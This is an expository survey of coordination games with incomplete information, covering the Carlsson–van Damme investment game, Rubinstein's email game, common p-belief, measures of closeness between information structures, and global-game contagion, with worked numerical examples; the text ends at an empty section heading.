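# Non-robust equilibria in common-value coordination games with incomplete information

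## The question and the concepts it needs

A coordination game is one in which an action becomes more attractive to each player as more of the others take it. Examples include depositors deciding whether to leave their money in a shaky bank and firms deciding whether to adopt a technology that pays off only if other firms adopt it. Game theorists predict behaviour in these games by looking for equilibria, which are combinations of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own choice. Coordination games tend to have several equilibria. In the bank example, everyone leaving their money in is one and everyone withdrawing it is another, because each depositor does best by doing what the others do.

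The players usually also lack information. Nobody knows exactly how sound the bank is, and each depositor has heard something different about it. A game has a common value when one such unknown fact, called the "state", affects everyone's payoff and the players' private signals matter only as evidence about it. Its equilibria depend on what the players know, what they know about each other's knowledge, and so on. No modeller gets all of this exactly right, so it matters whether an equilibrium persists when the players' information changes slightly.

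Some equilibria of common-value coordination games fail this test, including some in which every player strictly prefers their equilibrium action. Which equilibria fail depends on the kind of change considered, because an equilibrium can survive every small change of one kind and vanish under an arbitrarily small change of another.

### The investment game

Much of this literature uses an example due to Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme. *Global Games*, a survey by Morris and Shin (2000), opens with it. Two players each decide whether to invest. The number θ (theta) measures how good the investment is, and a player's payoff is as follows.

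| | Other player invests | Other player does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | θ | θ − 1 |
| Do not invest | 0 | 0 |

Suppose first that θ is common knowledge, meaning that both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Whatever the other player does, investing is best if θ is above 1 and not investing is best if θ is below 0. These two ranges are called the dominance regions.

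The interesting range lies between them. A player who expects the other to invest gets θ from investing, which is more than 0. A player who expects the other to stay out would get θ − 1, which is less than 0. So "both invest" and "neither invests" are both equilibria, and both are strict, in that a player who switched alone would actually lose by it. (There is a third equilibrium, in which each player invests with probability 1 − θ and both are exactly indifferent. It matters little here.)

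How confident must a player be in order to invest? Let p be the probability that he or she attaches to the other investing. The expected payoff from investing is

pθ + (1 − p)(θ − 1) = θ − (1 − p),

and this is at least 0 exactly when p is at least 1 − θ. At θ = 0.9 a 10% chance of company is enough. At θ = 0.4 the player needs to be 60% sure.

Setting p to 1/2 gives risk dominance. In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, an action is risk dominant if it is better when the other player is equally likely to take either action. Investing is therefore risk dominant exactly when θ exceeds 1/2. Yildiz's MIT lecture *Global Games* gives a more general definition that also covers asymmetric games. It adds up the confidence each player requires and calls the equilibrium risk dominant if the sum is below 1. For investing, the sum is 2(1 − θ), so the threshold is again 1/2.

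The risk-dominant equilibrium need not be the one that is better for the players. Whenever θ is above 0, both do better if both invest than if neither does. But when θ is between 0 and 1/2, investing requires more confidence in the other player than not investing does. Most of the theory's difficulties arise in this range.

In a version with many players, Morris and Shin let the payoff from investing be θ − 1 + l, where l is the proportion of the other players who invest. "All invest" and "none invests" are both strict equilibria for the same values of θ as before, and a player who regards every value of l between 0 and 1 as equally likely should again invest when θ exceeds 1/2.

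In the example, a player who stays out does not care what the other player does. Morris and Shin change this by adding a small amount δ to a player's payoff whenever the other player invests. This amount does not depend on the player's own choice, so the best replies and equilibria stay the same. But adding δ changes the players' interest in each other's choices, and therefore what they would want to tell each other before playing. If δ is positive, even a player who intends to stay out wants the other to invest.

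### Types, beliefs and equilibrium

With incomplete information, the players are unsure of θ. An information structure is the joint probability distribution of the state and the players' signals. It determines how accurate each signal is and how the signals are related to one another. A player's type is everything the player privately knows, which in simple models is just the signal. A strategy assigns an action to every type. A Bayes Nash equilibrium is a strategy for each player such that every type's action maximises that type's expected payoff given the other players' strategies (Wolitzky 2024, *Fundamental Solution Concepts*).

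In the investment game the condition is short. Investing yields θ, less 1 in the event that the other player stays out, so a type should invest when

expected θ, given the type ≥ probability that the other does not invest, given the type.

A made-up information structure illustrates the condition. Suppose θ is 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability, and each player sees a signal, high or low, that matches the state with probability 0.9. The two signals are independent given the state. A player's expected value of θ is 0.74 after a high signal and 0.26 after a low one. In either case, the probability that the other player has seen the same signal is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The table gives the expected gain from investing, for each signal, when the other player follows the strategy on the left.

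| Other player's strategy | Gain after a high signal | Gain after a low signal |
|---|---|---|
| Always invest | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Never invest | −0.26 | −0.74 |
| Invest only after a high signal | 0.56 | −0.56 |
| Invest only after a low signal | −0.08 | 0.08 |

In each row, the strategy is the best reply to itself, so the game has four pure-strategy equilibria, all strict. The last is perverse, since each player invests after bad news only because they expect the other to do the same, but the definition of equilibrium does not rule it out.

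The player with the high signal is 90% confident that θ is 0.8, which is a first-order belief. He or she also thinks it 82% likely that the other player is 90% confident that θ is 0.8, and 18% likely that the other is only 10% confident. This is a second-order belief. Third-order beliefs are about second-order beliefs, and so on, and all beliefs from the second order up are called higher-order beliefs. Levin (2006), in *Coordination and Higher Order Uncertainty*, points out that a single signal determines a player's beliefs of every order, provided that the information structure is common knowledge. Levin also regards this as a limitation, because a player's beliefs about the state then determine all of his or her beliefs about the other player.

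In the 1960s, John Harsanyi got around the limitation by letting a type stand for a whole hierarchy of beliefs, and later theorists proved that there is a space containing every consistent hierarchy. Bergemann, Morris and Veiel (2024), in *A Strategic Topology on Information Structures*, work in that space and define an information structure as a probability distribution over states and hierarchies. Their definition is slightly narrower than the one based on signals. For example, if both players also watch the same coin toss, their signals become richer, but their beliefs about the state don't change at any order. The coin toss can still affect play, because the players can use it to coordinate.

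A game is supermodular if its actions are ordered from lower to higher and a player finds higher actions more attractive when the others choose higher actions. With one-dimensional actions, this property reduces to what Yildiz (2024), in *Supermodularity*, calls increasing differences, meaning that the gain from switching to a higher action is at least as large when another player has done the same. In the investment game, the gain from investing is θ if the other player invests and θ − 1 if not, so the other player's investment raises it by 1.

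Supermodular games are much easier to analyze than games in general. If higher types in a supermodular game find higher actions more attractive and expect other types to be higher, the game has a largest and a smallest equilibrium, and every other equilibrium lies between them. In the made-up example, the largest is "always invest" and the smallest is "never invest", with the sensible and the perverse strategy in between. One can therefore prove that an equilibrium is unique by finding the largest and the smallest and showing that they coincide.

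### Common value, private value and common payoff

Three terms in this area sound alike and mean different things.

In a common-value game, a single unknown state enters every player's payoff. The usual example is a bank run. *Similarity of Information in Games* (Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar, 2026) describes one with exactly the payoffs above, where θ is the health of the bank, staying replaces investing, and running replaces not investing. Each depositor's signal is good or bad news about the bank's health, which concerns all depositors equally.

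In a private-value game, each player's payoff depends on their own signal. Basak and colleagues give the example of firms choosing whether to invest in a new technology, where each firm knows what the technology is worth to it and gains more if others also invest. Each firm's signal is that value itself, so seeing other firms' signals would give it no reason to revise the value.

In the made-up example, a player who has seen a high signal and then learns that the other player has seen a low one should lower their estimate of θ from 0.74 to 0.5, because the two signals cancel. If the 0.74 were instead the player's own private value, the news would not change it and would only help the player predict the other's action.

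For many purposes, the distinction between private and common values matters little. Levin plays it down because a player with a common value can work with the expected payoff given the signal and then reason as if the value were private. Morris and Shin's uniqueness theorem for private values and a uniform prior holds for any amount of noise in the signals, while their version for common values and general priors covers only small noise.

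A game has common payoffs if all players have the same payoff function, so they do equally well whatever happens. Two partners who split the proceeds of a joint project equally have common payoffs. The investment game has a common value but not common payoffs, because when one player invests alone, the investor gets θ − 1 and the other gets 0. Although players with common payoffs have no conflict of interest, Morris and Ui (2025), in *Incomplete Information Robustness*, construct a two-player game with common payoffs in which no Bayes Nash equilibrium is robust to small changes in information.

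### What happens to equilibria in the limit

When a sequence of games converges to a limit game, we can ask how the equilibria of the games in the sequence relate to the equilibria of the limit game. There are two directions to check, and the results differ.

If each game in the sequence has an equilibrium and these equilibria converge to some pattern of behaviour, that pattern is normally an equilibrium of the limit game. Wolitzky proves this in two lines. In each game in the sequence, a player's equilibrium action does at least as well as any alternative. This is a weak inequality between quantities that vary continuously, so it still holds in the limit.

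Equilibria can "appear in the limit", as they do in the investment game with known θ. For any θ below 0, even −0.01, staying out is strictly better whatever the other player does, so the only equilibrium is "neither invests". At θ = 0, "both invest" is also an equilibrium, though a weak one, because a player who expects the other to invest gets 0 either way. As θ rises to 0, this second equilibrium appears only at the limit, and it is not close to any equilibrium for θ below 0.

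This instance is harmless because the new equilibrium depends on a tie. A strict equilibrium cannot appear this way when only payoffs change and everyone knows them. At θ = 0.4, a player loses 0.4 by refusing to join an investing partner, and changing payoffs by 0.01 would not make refusing profitable. The same is true of small changes to the probabilities in the two-signal example. Even its perverse equilibrium, with a margin of only 0.08, remains an equilibrium for any signal accuracy above 0.8.

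Changes in information can eliminate every equilibrium with payoffs near those of a original equilibrium, which small changes in known payoffs cannot do. In 1989 Ariel Rubinstein described the email game, in which common knowledge of the payoffs supports a good equilibrium. If the players instead have only a finite number of levels of "I know that you know", however large, no equilibrium has payoffs close to those of the good one, as Kambhampati (2025) summarises the result in *Payoff Continuity in Games of Incomplete Information Across Models of Knowledge*. Two information structures can therefore agree on the first hundred orders of belief without being strategically close.

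Bergemann and colleagues identify the loosest notion of closeness between information structures under which the outcomes of play change continuously. Their result allows approximate equilibria, in which players may fall short of their best reply by a tiny amount, and lets players condition on coin tosses and the like. The notion relies on common p-belief. An event is common p-belief if every player assigns it a probability of p or more, every player also assigns a probability of p or more to all of them doing so, and so on without end. Two information structures are close if, with high probability, it is common p-belief, for some p near 1, that the players' beliefs under the two are close. When the list of possible beliefs is fixed and finite, or when types are independent of one another, this notion is the same as ordinary closeness of probabilities. Equilibria can therefore fail to be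 robust to small changes in probabilities only when there are at least two states and two players, types are correlated but not perfectly so, and the number of types has no upper limit.

The problem is worse if players must optimise exactly. Kambhampati cites a 2022 theorem by Fabien Gensbittel, Marcin Pęski and Jérôme Renault that exact equilibrium payoffs are continuous in every game only under a notion of closeness in which no two different information structures are close. Choosing a different measure of distance therefore does not solve the problem.

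The word "normally" above also needs a caveat. Wolitzky's argument applies safely when the set of types is finite and fixed. More generally, *Uniform Continuity of the Value of Zero-Sum Games with Differential Information* (Einy, Haimanko and colleagues, 2008) reports that both directions can fail for Bayes Nash equilibria, and that the known conditions for restoring the first limit how strongly the players' information can be interdependent. The game of Morris and Ui is an example. In the nearby games, the players' types contain details that carry almost no information about the state but allow the players to correlate their actions. The limit game lacks those details, and the behaviour that the sequence approaches is not a Bayes Nash equilibrium of it.

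### Robust to what

An equilibrium is robust if every game in a specified class of nearby games has an equilibrium with almost the same behaviour. Robustness therefore depends on the class, and the larger the class, the fewer equilibria are robust. Morris and Shin point out that some well-known refinements of equilibrium require only that the equilibrium persist in some nearby game, which is a far weaker condition.

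The literature has concentrated on a handful of changes:

- **Lost messages.** The players confirm the state to each other over a channel that occasionally fails, so that they reach many levels of mutual knowledge and never common knowledge.
- **Noisy signals.** Each player observes the state with a small error of his or her own.
- **Public signals.** All players see one further piece of evidence, which helps each of them to predict what the others believe as well as to estimate the state.
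- **More similar signals.** Each signal is distributed as before, but a player now thinks it likelier that the others have seen the same thing.
- **Rare payoff changes.** With small probability the payoffs are different from the ones the analyst wrote down, and the players may hold any beliefs about when this happens that are consistent with a common prior.
- **High-order changes.** Beliefs stay the same, or almost the same, up to some high order, and only beliefs beyond it differ.

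At θ = 0.4, "both invest" survives under the first two of the three possible classes considered here, but not the third. In the first, the payoffs shift a little but remain common knowledge, and the equilibrium survives because it is strict. In the second, the payoffs are no longer common knowledge but are still common p-belief for some p of 0.6 or more. A general result that Morris and Shin set out guarantees an equilibrium in which both players invest whenever this condition holds, since each needs only 60% confidence that the other will invest. In the third, θ is equally likely beforehand to lie anywhere, and each player receives a private signal of it with a small independent error. However small the error, the only equilibrium has each player investing above a signal of 1/2 and staying out below it, so two players who both see 0.4 stay out.

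## The email game: messages that may be lost

In the coordinated attack problem, a puzzle from computer science, two generals camp on opposite hills. If both attack an unprepared enemy they win, but a general who attacks alone suffers a heavy defeat. Only the first general learns whether the enemy is unprepared, and he can tell the second only by sending a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. So the second general sends back a confirmation, the first confirms the confirmation, and so on. *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) restates the standard result that generals who insist on never attacking alone can never attack, because whoever sent the last message does not know whether it arrived.

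Most people would accept a small risk of attacking alone. In *The Electronic Mail Game*, Rubinstein (1989) replaced the generals with players who accept such risks when the odds are good enough, but they still fail to coordinate.

### The game

Two players each choose A or B. The state is a or b, and a is more likely. Each player gets M if both choose A in state a or both choose B in state b. A player who chooses B alone loses L, which is larger than M. All other payoffs are 0.

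| | Other player chooses A | Other player chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| State a, choose A | M | 0 |
| State a, choose B | −L | 0 |
| State b, choose A | 0 | 0 |
| State b, choose B | −L | M |

Only player 1 learns the state. If it is b, player 1's computer automatically sends a message to player 2's computer, and each computer then automatically answers every message it receives. Each message is lost with probability ε, independently of the others, and the exchange stops at the first loss. Each player sees how many messages their own computer has sent, then chooses an action.

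The table lists the possible situations for ε = 0.1. It uses the prior of 0.51 for a and 0.49 for b from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*.

| State | Sent by player 1 | Sent by player 2 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0.049 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 0.0441 |
| b | 2 | 1 | 0.0397 |
| b | 2 | 2 | 0.0357 |
| b | … | … | … |

Within state b, the probabilities follow a geometric distribution, with each row 0.9 times as likely as the row above. Player 1 cannot tell the second row from the third, the fourth from the fifth, and so on. Player 2 cannot tell the first from the second, the third from the fourth, and so on. These overlapping pairs connect every row to the first.

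### Why nobody plays B

If M = 1 and L = 2, then in state b, A yields 0 whatever the other player does, while B yields 1 if the other player also chooses B and −2 otherwise. A player should therefore choose B only if the probability that the other player chooses B is at least 2/3. In general, the required probability is L/(L + M), which exceeds 1/2 because L exceeds M. The proof proceeds down the table.

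1. Player 1 has sent nothing, and so knows that the state is a. There A is better than B if player 2 chooses A, and no worse if player 2 chooses B. Player 1 chooses A.
2. Player 2 has received nothing. Either the state is a, or it is b and the first message went astray. The odds are 0.51 to 0.049, so player 2 puts about 0.91 on state a, where player 1 chooses A. Choosing A is worth at least 0.91, while B is worth at most −1.74, even if player 1 always chooses B in state b. Player 2 chooses A.
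3. Player 1 has sent one message and received no answer. Either the message went astray or it arrived and the answer went astray. The first is a little likelier, because the second needs a success before the failure. Its probability is 0.049/(0.049 + 0.0441), which equals 1/(2 − ε), or about 0.53. In that case player 2 has received nothing and chooses A, by step 2. The chance of company is at most 0.47 and B is worth at most −0.58, so player 1 chooses A.
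4. Player 2 has received one message, answered it and heard nothing more. With probability 0.53 the answer went astray, which leaves player 1 in the position of step 3, choosing A. The sum is the same as before, and player 2 chooses A.

The last two steps then repeat for two messages, three messages and so on. This process, called contagion, spreads A from the one type who knows that the state is a to every other type. The geometric distribution is memoryless, so whether a player's first or hundredth message went unanswered, the player assigns probability 0.53 to the other having received one message fewer than the player sent.

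The proof has a small gap at step 1, where A is only weakly better. If player 2 always chose B, player 1 would be indifferent in state a, and "both always choose B" is also an equilibrium. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, therefore claims uniqueness only among equilibria in which player 1 chooses A in state a. Morris and Shin close the gap by changing the payoffs so that an attack on a prepared enemy always fails, which makes staying put strictly better in the bad state.

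The argument works even if state a is unlikely. Suppose state a has a probability of 1% and messages fail 1% of the time. A player 2 who has received nothing then thinks the two states are about equally likely, which is still enough to rule out B. The rest of the argument is unchanged, so a state that occurs 1% of the time prevents coordination on B the other 99% of the time. Morris and Shin note that state a can be arbitrarily unlikely if the messages are reliable enough.

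With the original prior, each player earns 0.51 on average, all of it in state a. If the state were common knowledge, the players could match it every time and earn 1. Making messages more reliable doesn't narrow this gap. When each message is lost with probability ε = 0.000001, the players exchange a million messages on average in state b, but both still choose A.

### The trouble with confirmations

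Lost messages alone would do little harm. Suppose player 1's computer sends one message and player 2's computer never answers. Player 1 then knows that the state is b and believes with probability 0.9 that player 2 knows it too, which is well above the required 2/3. So there is an equilibrium in which player 1 chooses B whenever the state is b and player 2 chooses B whenever the message arrives. In state b, they coordinate 90% of the time.

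With automatic answers, player 1's confidence that player 2 has received the message still averages 0.9, but it now depends on whether an answer arrives. If one does, player 1 is certain. If none does, player 1's confidence falls to 0.47, which is too low to justify choosing B. Player 2 then has to worry about whether the answer arrived, which starts the unravelling.

The result depends on there being no upper limit on the number of messages, an assumption Morris and Shin call unrealistic. With a limit, whoever sends the last permitted message expects no answer and so learns nothing from silence. The sender believes with probability 0.9 that the message arrived, and can choose B. All the earlier types still choose A, for the reasons in the proof. The players therefore coordinate on B only if every permitted message arrives. In state b, the probability of this falls as the limit rises, from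 90% with a limit of one message to 35% with a limit of ten.

The players would also do better if they could commit in advance. Suppose they agree, in the game with unlimited confirmations, that player 1 will choose B whenever the state is b and player 2 will choose B after receiving at least one message. If both keep the agreement, player 1 earns 0.85 on average and player 2 earns 0.95, far more than 0.51. But a player 1 who receives no answer would want to break the agreement, and player 2 knows this. For this reason, Morris and Shin think the paradox matters more in economics than in computing, where a processor follows its protocol.

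The same problem arises in another of their examples, where every message arrives, but half the time it arrives at once and half the time it takes d seconds, and the players' clocks are not synchronised. Player 1 sends a single message announcing that the state is b. Payoffs accrue by the second, and each player chooses when to switch to B. Suppose that player 1 expects player 2 to switch y seconds after receiving the message. Player 2 is then equally likely to switch y or y + d seconds after the message is sent. Between those two times, B is worth (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5 per second to player 1, who therefore waits until y + d. Player 2, who expects player 1 to switch x seconds after sending, likewise waits until x seconds after receiving. An equilibrium would need x = y + d and y = x, which is impossible. Neither player ever switches, even if d is a thousandth of a second.

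Morris and Shin call Rubinstein's communication system foolish, but they argue that people often cannot choose how information reaches them. Two investors who each see a slightly noisy estimate of the same quantity are in much the same position as the email players, even though nobody designed their situation. The details of what the players observe still matter. *Observing Each Other's Observations in the Electronic Mail Game* (2015) adds information about the other player's observations, as when a general sees that his messenger has safely crossed the first valley. The players then face a further coordination game over how to evaluate that information.

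### From many levels of knowledge to common p-belief

If player 1's computer has sent two messages, player 1 knows that the state is b and that player 2 knows it. Player 1 does not know whether the second message arrived, so player 1 does not know whether player 2 knows that player 1 knows that player 2 knows the state. More messages add more levels of such knowledge. Rubinstein thought it natural to regard a large number of levels as almost common knowledge, and by that standard his result is a paradox.

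Many levels of knowledge are not, however, close to common knowledge when it comes to choosing an action. Each player's choice depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects, and so on up the hierarchy. More messages add levels that hold with certainty, but the next level still holds only with probability 0.47, below the 2/3 that B needs.

Common p-belief requires a probability of at least p at every level of belief about others' beliefs. Monderer and Samet (1989) introduced the idea in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, along with a second definition that avoids the infinite list of levels. An event is evident p-belief if, whenever it happens, everyone believes with probability at least p that it has happened. State b is common p-belief if some evident p-belief event has occurred and, whenever that event occurs, everyone believes b with probability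 at least p.

The event that the first message arrived covers the third row of the table and every row below it. When it occurs, both players know that the state is b. Only a player 1 who has received no answer doubts that the message arrived, and that type believes it did with probability (1 − ε)/(2 − ε), or 0.47. So b is common 0.47-belief whenever the first message arrives. No other event gives a higher level of common belief, because any candidate has a first row that one player cannot tell from the row above, and that player assigns the first row a probability of at most 0.47.

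| ε | Highest p at which b is ever common p-belief |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.474 |
| 0.01 | 0.497 |
| 0.001 | 0.4997 |
| 0 | 1 |

The figure rises towards 1/2 as the messages become more reliable, then jumps to 1 when they are perfect. Liang suggests that the jump in behaviour may be less surprising than it looks, because the players' information also changes abruptly. At ε = 0 only two situations have positive probability, and both players can tell them apart. At any positive ε there are infinitely many, and the players confuse neighbouring ones. Liang describes common p-belief as common "almost-knowledge", in contrast to Rubinstein's "almost-common" knowledge.

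Choosing B is worthwhile only if a player assigns probability at least L/(L + M) to the other player choosing B. In the email game, a player 1 who has had no answer assigns probability (1 − ε)/(2 − ε) to the first message having arrived. This is high enough if and only if L is at most (1 − ε)M. There is then an equilibrium in which player 1 chooses B whenever the state is b and player 2 chooses B after receiving at least one message. With L = 1 and M = 2, for example, the required probability is only 1/3. If ε = 0.1, a player 1 who has had no answer expects 0.47 × 2 − 0.53 × 1, or about 0.42, from choosing B. "Always A" also remains an equilibrium, because there is no state in which B is the best choice regardless of what the other player does, and so no state from which B could spread.

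Players can also choose B in equilibrium, even with L = 2 and M = 1, if a player who chooses A in state b while the other chooses B also loses L. Morris and Shin make this change to remove the generals' conflict of interest, since neither now gains by leaving the other to attack alone. Choosing A is now risky too, so the probability a player must assign to the other choosing B before choosing it falls to L/(2L + M), or 0.4. The email game's 0.47 is now enough. Because the required probability is below 1/2, the critical path theorem guarantees an equilibrium in which players choose B under any system of messages, as long as the prior probability of state b is high enough.

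Monderer and Samet's main result in 1989 starts with a game that has finitely many actions and a strict equilibrium when the payoffs are common knowledge. If the payoffs are instead common p-belief with high probability, for p near 1, the new game has an equilibrium in which the players almost always behave as they did in the old one.

Oyama (2015), in lecture slides also titled *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs*, gives a short proof. Because the original equilibrium is strict, each player's action remains the best reply as long as the others are sufficiently likely to play their parts. Let p be a probability that is high enough for every player. For (B, B) in state b, with M = 1 and L = 2, any p of at least 2/3 works. The proof makes all types who believe with probability at least p that the payoffs are common p-belief play the original equilibrium. The remaining types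 play an equilibrium among themselves, given what the first group does. The first group's actions are also best replies, because each type in it believes with probability at least p that the payoffs are common p-belief, in which case the other players are in the first group too and play their parts.

The theorem does not help the email players because b is never common 2/3-belief. If there is instead a single message with no reply, b is common 0.9-belief whenever the message arrives, and the same reasoning supports B.

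The restriction to finitely many actions matters. In an example from Morris and Shin, two friends plan to meet somewhere along a street with an open-air bar at point 0 and a restaurant at point 1. They prefer the bar in dry weather and the restaurant in wet weather, and each loses the square of the distance between them. One friend sees the weather, while the other sees a forecast that is right with probability 1 − ε. If the forecast were perfect, going to the bar when it is dry and the restaurant when it is wet would be a strict equilibrium.

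With an imperfect forecast, each friend chooses a location partway towards where the other would be if the forecast were wrong. In dry weather the first friend goes to (1 − ε) times the second friend's dry-forecast location plus ε times the second friend's wet-forecast location. The gap between the first friend's dry and wet locations is therefore 1 − 2ε times the second friend's gap. By the same reasoning, the second friend's gap is 1 − 2ε times the first's, so both gaps must be zero. In every equilibrium the friends meet at the same spot whatever the weather, even though the weather is common (1 − ε)-belief.

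### Measuring how close two information structures are

So far the comparison has been with common knowledge, but one can also ask when any two information structures are close enough for players to behave similarly under both. The answer is straightforward for a single decision-maker. In *Proximity of Information in Games with Incomplete Information*, Monderer and Samet (1996) imagine a share price that is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $10. An investor knows only whether the price is below $5, and buys if it is. If the investor instead knows only whether the price is below $5.02, the old plan can no longer be followed exactly, but buying below $5.02 is almost as good.

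With two players, each person's information can stay almost the same while behaviour changes completely. In Monderer and Samet's example, the state is a whole number. Numbers far from zero are very unlikely, but any two neighbours are about equally likely. Each player chooses Even, Odd or Cooperate. Even pays 6 if the number is even, Odd pays 6 if it is odd, and Cooperate pays 4 if the other player also cooperates. Every other outcome pays 0. Player 1 learns only that the number is in a pair such as {0, 1} or {2, 3}. Player 2's pairs are shifted by one, such as {1, 2} or {3, 4}. Even and Odd then each pay about 3 on average, so there is an equilibrium in which both players always cooperate and get 4.

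Suppose player 1 can now distinguish the two numbers in a single remote pair, say {1000, 1001}. At 1000, player 1 knows that the number is even and takes the 6. When player 2 learns that the number is 999 or 1000, there is at best an even chance that player 1 will cooperate. Cooperating is then worth about 2 and betting about 3, so player 2 bets. Player 1 then stops cooperating at {998, 999}, and so on through all the numbers. Neither player ever cooperates, although player 1's information has changed only in a very unlikely event. Even if the players tolerate a loss of up to 0.1, they never cooperate with a probability above 0.04.

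Monderer and Samet's measure of distance accounts for this kind of spread. They hold the states and their probabilities fixed and describe each player's information as a partition, meaning a division of the states into cells. The player learns which cell the true state is in. Two steps give the distance:

- At a given state, compare each player's cell under the two structures. The information is ε-close there if, for every player, at most a fraction ε of each cell's probability lies outside the other.
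- The structures are within ε of each other if, with probability at least 1 − ε, the information is ε-close and it is common (1 − ε)-belief that it is.

The number game fails the second step. At 999, player 2 thinks there is about a 50% chance that the number is 1000, where player 1's information has changed a lot. At 998, player 1 thinks there is about a 50% chance that player 2 is in that position. The same reasoning continues through all the numbers, so closeness is not common p-belief anywhere once p is much above 1/2.

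Monderer and Samet prove that if two structures are close in this sense, then for every equilibrium under one there is an approximate equilibrium under the other in which the players behave differently only with small probability. The same bound holds for all games with payoffs in a given range. They also prove that no looser measure would work, because for any two structures that are not close, there is a game with an equilibrium that has no such counterpart. The game they construct is a coordination game with a safe action, much like Rubinstein's. Roughly, each player earns 1 if everyone correctly announces his or her own information and nothing if anyone fails to, but can instead take a safe payment of slightly less than 1.

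Kajii and Morris, in *Payoff Continuity in Incomplete Information Games* (1998), instead hold the states and types fixed and change the common prior, the probability distribution over them. Two priors are close if they give every event nearly the same probability and if, with high probability, it is approximate common knowledge that each type's beliefs are nearly the same under both. They show that these conditions are necessary and sufficient for every equilibrium under one prior to have an approximate equilibrium under the other with nearly the same payoffs.

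Kajii and Morris's proof contained a mistake, which Rothschild (2005) found and repaired in a comment also titled *Payoff Continuity in Incomplete Information Games*. The mistake concerned types that have positive probability under one prior and zero probability under the other. The definitions treat a type with zero probability as believing everything, including that beliefs are close when they are not. Rothschild's repair also improves the bound. Suppose that the distance between the priors is δ and that no change of actions alters a player's payoff by more than K. Then there is an equilibrium in which no type could gain more than 5δK by switching to its best reply, compared with 6δK in Kajii and Morris's result. In a game with K = 3 and a distance of 0.01, the gain is at most 0.15.

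Both continuity results need approximate equilibria because exact best replies can depend on negligible gains. If the two friends' forecast is wrong 1% of the time and they still go to the bar or the restaurant as planned, each could gain only 0.0001 by adjusting slightly towards the other's possible mistake. The plan is therefore no longer an exact equilibrium, but it is still an excellent approximate one. The 1989 theorem can use exact equilibria because it starts from a strict equilibrium with finitely many actions, so every player prefers their equilibrium action by some positive margin.

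Whether an agreement counts as an approximate equilibrium also depends on how the loss from keeping to it is measured. Suppose again that the players in the email game agree that player 1 chooses B whenever the state is b and player 2 chooses B after at least one message. Only the type of player 1 who has received no answer would want to deviate. That type loses 0.58 by keeping to the agreement, but player 1's average loss across all types is only 0.05. As messages become more reliable, the average loss goes to zero because that type becomes rare, but the type's own loss never falls below 0.5. If only averages counted, the agreement would be an approximate equilibrium and the paradox would disappear. Monderer and Samet, like Kajii and Morris, require every type to be close to its best reply, and the agreement does not meet that standard.

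For 27 years nobody knew whether the two measures of distance were equivalent. The difficulty was matching types. Kajii and Morris fix the types in advance, so it is clear which type under one prior corresponds to which under the other. With partitions, the match between new and old cells has to be chosen. Kajii and Morris conjectured that two structures are close in Monderer and Samet's sense exactly when the cells can be labeled so that the structures are close in Kajii and Morris's sense.

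Kambhampati proved the conjecture in December 2025. The labelling gives a new cell the same name as an old one when each contains more than half of the other's probability. A cell cannot share more than half of its probability with two separate cells, so it has at most one match. New cells without a match get new names. Suppose a player at first knows nothing about a state that is "high" with probability 0.99 and "low" with probability 0.01, and then learns which it is. The "high" cell should inherit the old name, because a player who learns that the state is high learns what was already almost certain. If the "low" cell inherited the name instead, a minor change would look like a reversal of the player's beliefs.

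With the right labels, a distance of at most ε in Monderer and Samet's sense implies a distance of at most ε in Kajii and Morris's. In the other direction the bound is (N + 1)ε, where N is the number of players. Both bounds hold for any ε below 1/2. The equivalence was not obvious, because the two original theorems treat payoffs differently. Kajii and Morris allow payoffs to depend directly on types as well as on the state. Monderer and Samet have a stricter test of whether payoffs are similar, because they average the differences state by state. Kajii and Morris compare only the overall averages, so gains in some states can cancel losses in others. Kambhampati's proof covers information structures that come from partitions of a common set of states. The measure of Bergemann and colleagues needs no labels, because it compares the players' hierarchies of belief directly.

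## A two-player game with slightly noisy signals

The email players fail to coordinate because of an odd communication system, but a small measurement error is enough to set off the same kind of contagion. Van Damme and Carlsson showed this in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993) by studying what they called global games, in which chance draws the payoffs from some class of games and each player observes the draw with a little noise.

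Take the investment game, and suppose that θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between −10 and 10. Each player sees a signal equal to θ plus an error. The two errors are independent, and each is equally likely to be anything from −0.1 to 0.1. A player who sees 0.4 therefore knows that θ is between 0.3 and 0.5 and expects it to be 0.4. The same player knows that the other's signal is between 0.2 and 0.6. A player with signal x gains from investing

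x − (probability that the other player stays out, given x).

### Eliminating strategies from both ends

A player with a signal below 0 expects θ to be negative, and so expects to lose by investing even if the other player is certain to invest. A player with a signal above 1 expects to gain by investing even if the other is certain to stay out.

A player with a signal of 0.05 does have to consider what the other player will do. Investing at signals below 0 is already ruled out, so at best the other player invests at every signal above 0. But a player who sees 0.05 thinks it 28% likely that the other's signal is below 0, so investing is worth at most 0.05 − 0.28 = −0.23. The same calculation rules out investing at any signal below 0.107, where the signal equals the probability that the other's signal is below 0. Players with signals just above 0.107 now have less reason to expect the other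 to invest, which rules out investing at some of their signals too. A symmetric argument works downwards from 1 and rules out staying out.

| Round | Players stay out below | Players invest above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.107 | 0.893 |
| 3 | 0.186 | 0.814 |
| 4 | 0.245 | 0.755 |
| 5 | 0.292 | 0.708 |
| 10 | 0.421 | 0.579 |
| 20 | 0.488 | 0.512 |

The process cannot stall before it reaches 1/2. Suppose the players had ruled out investing below some signal k, with k less than 1/2, and could get no further. A player who sees exactly k thinks it 50% likely that the other's signal is below k, so investing is worth at most k − 1/2, which is negative. It is still negative for signals slightly above k, so the elimination continues. The same reasoning applies from above. The only strategy left is to invest if the signal exceeds 1/2 and to stay out if it is lower. (At exactly 1/2 a player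 is indifferent.)

Game theorists call an action rationalizable if it survives this kind of elimination. Every equilibrium action is rationalizable, so the surviving strategy is also the only equilibrium. The result requires only that the players are rational, that they expect each other to be rational, and so on. They don't need to have settled on an equilibrium beforehand.

Smaller errors make each step shorter. With errors of up to 0.1, it takes nine rounds to rule out investing at a signal of 0.4. With errors of up to 0.01, it takes about 70 rounds, but the process ends at the same cutoff.

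### Why the probability is one half

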